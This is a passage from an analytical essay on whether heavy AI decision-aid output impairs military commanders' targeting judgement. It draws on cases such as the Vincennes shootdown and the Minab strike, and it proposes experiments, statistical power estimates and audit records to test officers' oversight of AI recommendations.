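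Captain Will Rogers launched his missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off, while his ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, Aegis recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a large part.

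This differs slightly from the account by Kahn and colleagues, in which the system identified the airliner as civilian and the crew rejected the identification. Aegis recorded the correct height and code, but the crew had to interpret them. The large screens in the combat centre did not show height, so someone had to read it from a smaller display and say it aloud. Rogers was acting more on what people told him than on what the system had recorded.

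Rogers commanded one ship, so he was less senior than the generals and admirals at the centre of the overload debate. But he radioed an admiral's headquarters that he intended to fire, and the headquarters agreed, provided that he first warned the aircraft. It had far less information than the ship and very little time to ask for more. If Rogers had received only a summary from Aegis, it might have corrected the crew's story, but the headquarters heard only that story and had nothing to compare it with.

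At Minab, if CNN's sources are right, commanders also had correct information in their systems and acted against it. The planners of the Iran campaign were under different pressures from the crew of the Vincennes, who believed they were about to come under attack. The planners were choosing when to start a war and could have left a doubtful building for the second day.

### Why these cases cannot isolate volume

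Several things changed at once in each war, so a comparison with an earlier, slower campaign would not separate their effects. Before the strikes on Iran, the number of targets rose, the deadline shortened, the civilian-protection staff shrank and Maven took over more of the work. In Gaza, the army reportedly loosened its rules on civilian deaths while it expanded its list of targets. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) objects to asking whether AI misidentified the school for a related reason, which is that the question treats AI as a separate source of error instead of one part of a larger targeting system.

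Fatal mistakes also happen when the volume of information is low. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The crew and analysts had followed one car for about eight hours and misread what they saw. More time might only have strengthened their belief in the wrong explanation.

A count of mistakes alone cannot show that judgement got worse, because more strikes produce more mistakes even when officers judge as well as before. To tell whether judgement got worse, we would need to know the accuracy of all the strikes, which Feldstein asked about.

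The known cases are also unrepresentative. The world learned about Minab because the missiles killed so many children in a building that anyone could find on a satellite image. A mistaken strike on an abandoned warehouse may never become news, and neither will a case where a tired general, reviewing the four-hundredth target of the night, asked for a newer photograph and took the target off the list.

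## What evidence would settle the question?

To find out whether volume itself harms command decisions, researchers would have to keep the battle the same and change only the amount of AI output. Many things changed at once in recent wars, and the trials of new tools never raised output in steps. If senior officers can cope, they should still make accurate, timely decisions as output rises and be able to explain their decisions. If they can't, their accuracy, speed or ability to explain should start to decline at some point.

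### What each side predicts

| As AI output rises | If officers cope | If it outgrows them |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | About the same share | A growing share past some volume |
| Time to decide | Within the deadline | A growing queue, or approvals too quick for a real check |
| Explaining a decision | Officers can name the evidence and the main doubt | They can only repeat the summary |
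| Important reports that the software left out | Officers notice the gap and ask | They notice fewer gaps |

Every officer would fail at some volume, since nobody could judge 10,000 strikes a day, but that volume matters only if a headquarters is likely to reach it. Both sides should therefore agree on the range of volumes to test before the study starts, perhaps from a quiet day up to twice the busiest day of a recent campaign. They should also agree on how large a rise in errors would matter, because no study can prove that errors did not rise at all.

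If errors stayed within that limit up to the top of the range, and officers could still explain their decisions, the pessimists would be wrong about volume. If errors passed the limit on an ordinary wartime day, the optimists would be wrong. If errors passed it only at a volume between an ordinary day's and the busiest day's, officers could cope until a surge.

The arguments for optimism can also be tested. If filtering protects senior officers, the number of reports reaching them should barely change when sensors collect ten times as much, and a check of the discarded reports should find little that mattered. If staffs absorb the work, larger staffs should handle more information before their performance breaks down. If experience tells officers what to ignore, generals should lose less accuracy than majors as volume rises. If generals start out more accurate but lose accuracy just as fast,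 experience has made them more accurate but hasn't helped them cope with volume.

A comparison with staff who work without AI would show whether the tool helps, but not whether officers can cope with the volume of its output. Suppose officers accept 12 per cent of bad proposals when their staff work without AI, 5 per cent with a little AI output and 9 per cent with a lot. The tool helps at both volumes, but the officers are not coping with the higher one. An army with these results should keep the tool and limit how much of its output reaches the commander.

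To test whether officers lose the skill to question AI, researchers would have to follow junior officers for years, have some of them regularly work without the software, and eventually give everyone the same scenarios.

### A study with generals and their staffs

American policy already favours testing systems with their real users. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that operational testing measures whether a system can accomplish its mission when representative personnel use it in the planned environment. For a tool that briefs three-star commanders, the representative user is a three-star commander with a staff. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets out how to test AI-enabled systems this way. The department's guidebook for earlier stages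 of development, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), also calls for testing for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability.

The methods for testing the people are less developed than the policy. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and concludes that AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, make human supervision harder. It leaves the testing of supervision to later research because that requires experiments with people, which the review did not cover.

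A suitable study could work like this:

1. Each general brings a core staff and fights a simulated campaign for several days, long enough for everyone to get tired.
2. The battle is equally difficult each day, but the AI decision aid sends the general 10, 30 or 90 items. On one day, the staff handle the same sensor reports without AI.
3. Different headquarters get these conditions in different orders, so that practice and fatigue do not favour any one of them.
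4. The organisers plant errors and omissions, at the same rate and of the same difficulty at every volume.
5. The researchers publish their predictions and their method of analysis before the first session.

The items should include both summaries to read and requests to approve, and the researchers should vary the number of each separately, because a general might easily manage 90 short summaries but not 90 approvals.

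The planted errors should resemble real ones. A target record might describe a barracks that has since become a school, as at Minab. A plan might need more fuel than the force has, or the software might omit a prisoner's statement that contradicts its main assessment. Omissions are especially important because Kahn and colleagues could not test them at West Point. The errors also have to be fairly rare, since a general who finds half of a tool's advice wrong will soon ignore all of it.

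Scenarios about an enemy's intentions need more preparation than scenarios about buildings. The scenario writers could decide in advance what the enemy will do and scatter clues among the reports. Researchers would then score whether each general drew the conclusion the available clues supported, regardless of whether the plan succeeded. Retired commanders could grade the plans without knowing how much AI output each general had received.

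The AI decision aid could also spoil the comparison by behaving differently each time. Richard and colleagues describe how a planning agent can give two staffs different plans for the same problem, even when neither staff has made a mistake. An agent that stores earlier work can also change from week to week while its version number stays the same. The organisers could avoid this by recording the software's output in advance and showing every headquarters the same recordings. But officers could not then ask the software follow-up questions, which might help them catch an error. Some headquarters should therefore repeat the exercise with live software.

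### Measuring workload, awareness and decisions

The NASA Task Load Index, the usual workload questionnaire, reflects how busy people are. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* covers 19 articles that used a set of simulated cockpit tasks. Average scores were about 25 on the easy versions and 63 on the hard ones, and rose with the number of events people had to handle. But a questionnaire given at the end of a task can't show when the load peaked, as *Multimodal EEG and Eye-Tracking Assessment of Perceived Mental Workload and Situation Awareness* points out. A general who had three calm hours and 20 overwhelming minutes might report a moderate load.

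People under heavy load are worse at judging how long a task took, according to *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices*, so researchers should time each approval rather than rely on a general's estimate. They could also add a second task, such as answering routine radio calls.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating workload without questionnaires or body sensors. On a submarine, they would use data the vessel already records, such as its depth, the number of nearby ships and how often it manoeuvres. A headquarters might use the number of pending requests and unread messages. Conklin and colleagues have not yet shown that such data predict how well people review AI output, and they say a clear negative result would be worth publishing.

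Self-ratings of situation awareness are a poor substitute for a test. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 reviews covering at least 477 studies. Most of the studies that compared self-ratings with scores on questions that had right answers found no significant correlation. Self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload. People may also rate their awareness more highly after a success, so a general who won a simulated battle by luck could sincerely report an excellent grasp of it.

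Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT, a method that freezes the simulation at unpredictable moments and questions people about it. It detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that used it properly. Reviewers disagree about whether the interruptions disturb people. None of the 11 studies that checked found that SAGAT harmed performance or raised workload. Six of 15 studies found such harm from a method that asks questions without stopping the simulation.

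The US Army has already used this approach with a large headquarters. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* (Buchler, Fitzhugh and colleagues, 2016) reports on a two-week exercise with the staffs of a division and two brigades. Software logged 19,168 emails among 213 people. Twice a day, a quiz of about eight questions appeared on the core staff's screens, and the researchers scored the answers against what had happened in the simulation. In the second week, people who emailed more colleagues tended to know less about the battle. Sending messages may have distracted them, or people who knew less may have sent more requests for information. The researchers did not have the emails' contents, which might have settled this.

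Buchler and colleagues gave everyone the same kinds of question, such as how long ago the last medical evacuation took place. A general doesn't need to remember that. It would be better to ask a general which report most contradicts the current plan, what the staff still don't know and what would justify changing the decision. These questions would test whether the general understands the grounds for a decision as well as the state of the battle.

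Researchers should measure decisions by counting the wrong recommendations that officers accept and the right ones they reject. Researchers also need to record the time from a request's arrival to the decision, including any wait in a queue.

### How many officers would it take?

The West Point study offers a useful size of effect to look for. Suppose that generals follow wrong advice at the cadets' rate, 3.9 per cent, when AI output is low and at the public's rate, 9.0 per cent, when it is high. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference, using the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, each group needs n independent judgements:

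n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.039 and p₂ is 0.090, so n is about 360 judgements per group. If every officer makes ten judgements, 36 officers per group would be enough only if each officer's judgements were independent of one another. A careless officer is likely to be careless several times, so ten judgements from one person carry less information than one each from ten people. With a correlation of 0.2 between an officer's judgements, the number of judgements needed rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. Each group then needs 360 × 2.8 ÷ 10, or about 101 officers.

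| Comparison | Officers needed |
|---|---|
| Separate groups, ten judgements each | 101 per group, 202 in total |
| Separate groups, 20 judgements each | 87 per group, 174 in total |
| Separate groups, errors rise only from 3.9% to 6.0% | 468 per group, 936 in total |
| The same officers at both volumes | About 34 to 68 in total |

The United States had 851 active-duty generals and admirals at the end of July 2026, according to Vanguard's *US cut number of generals, admirals by 20%* (2026). The simplest study would need nearly a quarter of them. The pool may soon shrink. The Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals* (2026) reports an order to complete a 20 per cent cut by 1 January. Federal News Network's *Pentagon to cut 20% of general and admiral positions by Jan. 1* (2026) estimates that around 680 would remain, in which case the study would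 need about 30 per cent of them.

Not all the generals and admirals invited would agree to take part. At West Point, 44.6 per cent of invited cadets completed the survey, which took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a small amount of course credit. At the same rate, researchers would have to invite about 453 generals and admirals to get 202, and would be asking for days of their time.

The highest ranks have too few officers for this design, even if all of them took part. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Framework for Congressional Management of DOD General and Flag Officers* (2026) counts 36 four-star and 144 three-star officers in September 2025, or 180 in total. Another 259 had two stars and 409 had one. Many one-star officers are deputies or hold staff posts, so fewer officers command forces than these counts include.

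Asking each officer for more judgements helps only a little. If judgements by the same officer have a correlation of 0.2, a study would need at least 72 officers per group, even with hundreds of judgements from each. Testing the same officers at both volumes helps much more, because each can be compared with themselves. The study would then need 34 officers if their judgements are as closely correlated between volumes as within them, or 68 if the correlation between volumes is only half as strong. These numbers are approximate, and comparing more than two volumes would require more officers.

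Realistic error rates would lengthen the sessions. About half of the advice at West Point was wrong, so about 180 of the 360 judgements involved wrong advice. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, an officer would have to consider 100 of them to encounter ten errors. At ten minutes each, that would take nearly 17 hours, which is another reason for the study to last several days.

A small study could also be falsely reassuring. If the error rate rose from 3.9 to 6.0 per cent, officers would be accepting about 50 per cent more bad recommendations, but a study comparing separate groups would need more generals and admirals than the United States has to detect the rise. If a study of 40 generals found no significant rise, it would rule out a collapse in judgement but not a dangerous decline. Researchers should therefore report the largest increase in errors that their results cannot rule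 out.

Colonels and navy captains at the war colleges could make up most of the participants. Lushenko got nearly 100 usable responses from officers at two of these colleges, but that survey took much less effort than a simulated campaign would. A smaller group of generals could do the same scenarios, to check whether their errors rise at a similar volume of information. Kahn and colleagues also call for experiments with mid- to late-career officers and suggest testing teams, which would help separate an individual's mistakes from those caused by a headquarters' procedures.

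### Why rank could change the answer

A brigade commander may have to approve a strike within minutes, while a four-star commander may have days to choose between two plans. Overload would probably lead to delays or hurried approvals at the brigade. The four-star commander might still decide on time but understand the situation less well, because several layers of people and software had summarised the evidence first.

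Averaging results across levels of command could hide a serious problem. If brigade commanders' error rate rose from 4 to 12 per cent while that of more senior commanders stayed at 4, the average in a study with one brigade commander for every three more senior ones would rise only to 6 per cent. Researchers should publish a separate result for each level, even if small samples make some results imprecise.

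The time an officer has to decide may matter more than rank. Richard and colleagues cite studies of people who supervise remote vehicles or several machines at once. In these studies, the time people had to intervene was one of the strongest predictors of how well they took over, and it often mattered more than experience. If command works the same way, a general might do little better than a major when each has two minutes to approve a strike. A study could test this by giving both ranks the same decisions with short and long deadlines.

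### Records from real operations

Field records could show what officers do when the deadlines and weapons are real. The Pentagon's Maven system may already collect some of the data researchers need. In a demonstration Lyngaas describes, it moved possible targets into a workflow for leaders to consider. If Maven tracks each target from detection to approval, its logs could show when each person opened the case and when they decided.

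| Record | What it could help to show | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on each approval | Whether checks get shorter on busy days | The headquarters and those who run its software |
| Rejections, with reasons | Whether officers still challenge recommendations | The headquarters |
| Reviews of a random sample of strikes | Whether the share of mistakes rises with volume | Commands and intelligence agencies |
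| Samples of discarded reports | What the filter kept from the commander | Intelligence staff and those who run the filter |

Each of these records could mislead by itself. A commander may click "approve" after 20 seconds because the staff have already spent three hours on the case. The logs should therefore cover the whole process, including conversations away from the screen where possible.

Approval rates are also ambiguous because, as Richard and colleagues note, they rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. They recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them. Suppose a headquarters rejects 8 per cent of recommendations at 20 a day and 1 per cent at 200 a day. If a careful review finds that 8 per cent of recommendations were wrong on the quiet days and 1 per cent on the busy ones, the officers may have judged well. If 8 per cent were wrong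 throughout, the officers approved at least 14 of the 16 bad recommendations on each busy day.

Strike reviews could supply those error rates, but only if they include strikes that nobody has complained about. The United States has weakened its ability to collect this information. According to Military Times, the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding had ended for a platform to manage civilian harm data, and that a senior committee overseeing the work had stopped meeting. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty told Congress that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting of civilians.

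Auditors can check a filter only if somebody keeps what it removes. Conklin and colleagues would save every item their software handles without a human and have people regularly review a sample. The sample has to be large. If auditors read 300 discarded reports and find nothing important, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of discarded reports matter. A filter that discards 3,000 reports a day could still be removing up to 30 important ones daily.

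Armies could learn more from these records by planning how they introduce new tools. The US Army is giving NGC2 to its units in stages, so it could compare headquarters that have the system with similar ones that are still waiting, before and after each delivery. This would need no extra generals, but it would be less reliable than an experiment because the Army may choose its best-prepared units first.

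### What secrecy allows

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. A log of approvals could reveal targets, intelligence sources and the times when a headquarters is busiest. An enemy who knew how much information a commander can handle could create enough decoys to exceed that limit.

Armed forces could still publish a good deal of evidence without revealing sensitive details. A report might give the change in errors when the volume of information doubles, without giving the starting volume. It might also give the share of important reports in a sample of those a filter discarded. Independent reviewers with security clearances could check the original records and publish their method and overall findings. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) proposes independent boards to investigate failures involving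 AI, along with after-action reports on where AI choices worked. Calculating an error rate requires records of both failures and successes.

Official auditors have already shown that some information can be published. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the US Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The Pentagon division that helps to teach its guidelines on responsible AI had filled only three of ten authorised posts by February. The records may therefore not exist for some tools, even if the Pentagon is willing to release them.

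Congress can require agencies to collect this evidence. *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes a section of the annual defence bill that requires heads of intelligence agencies to track and evaluate the performance of their AI, including its efficacy and safety. The wording is general, and Toh warns that the requirement could become a box-checking exercise unless agencies turn it into concrete specifications. The time per approval, the rejection rate and the share of important reports that a filter discards would be concrete enough.

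CSET has proposed a certification routine that could produce much of the remaining evidence. It recommends that people who use AI decision aids in lethal operations pass an examination, and that units renew their certification regularly, share performance data with analysts, and document both software flaws and user mistakes. If each certification included planted errors at two or three volumes of information and tested the commander as well as the operators, an army could collect results from dozens of headquarters over several years. Repeating the tests would also show whether a result still held after the software changed, which a single large experiment could not show.
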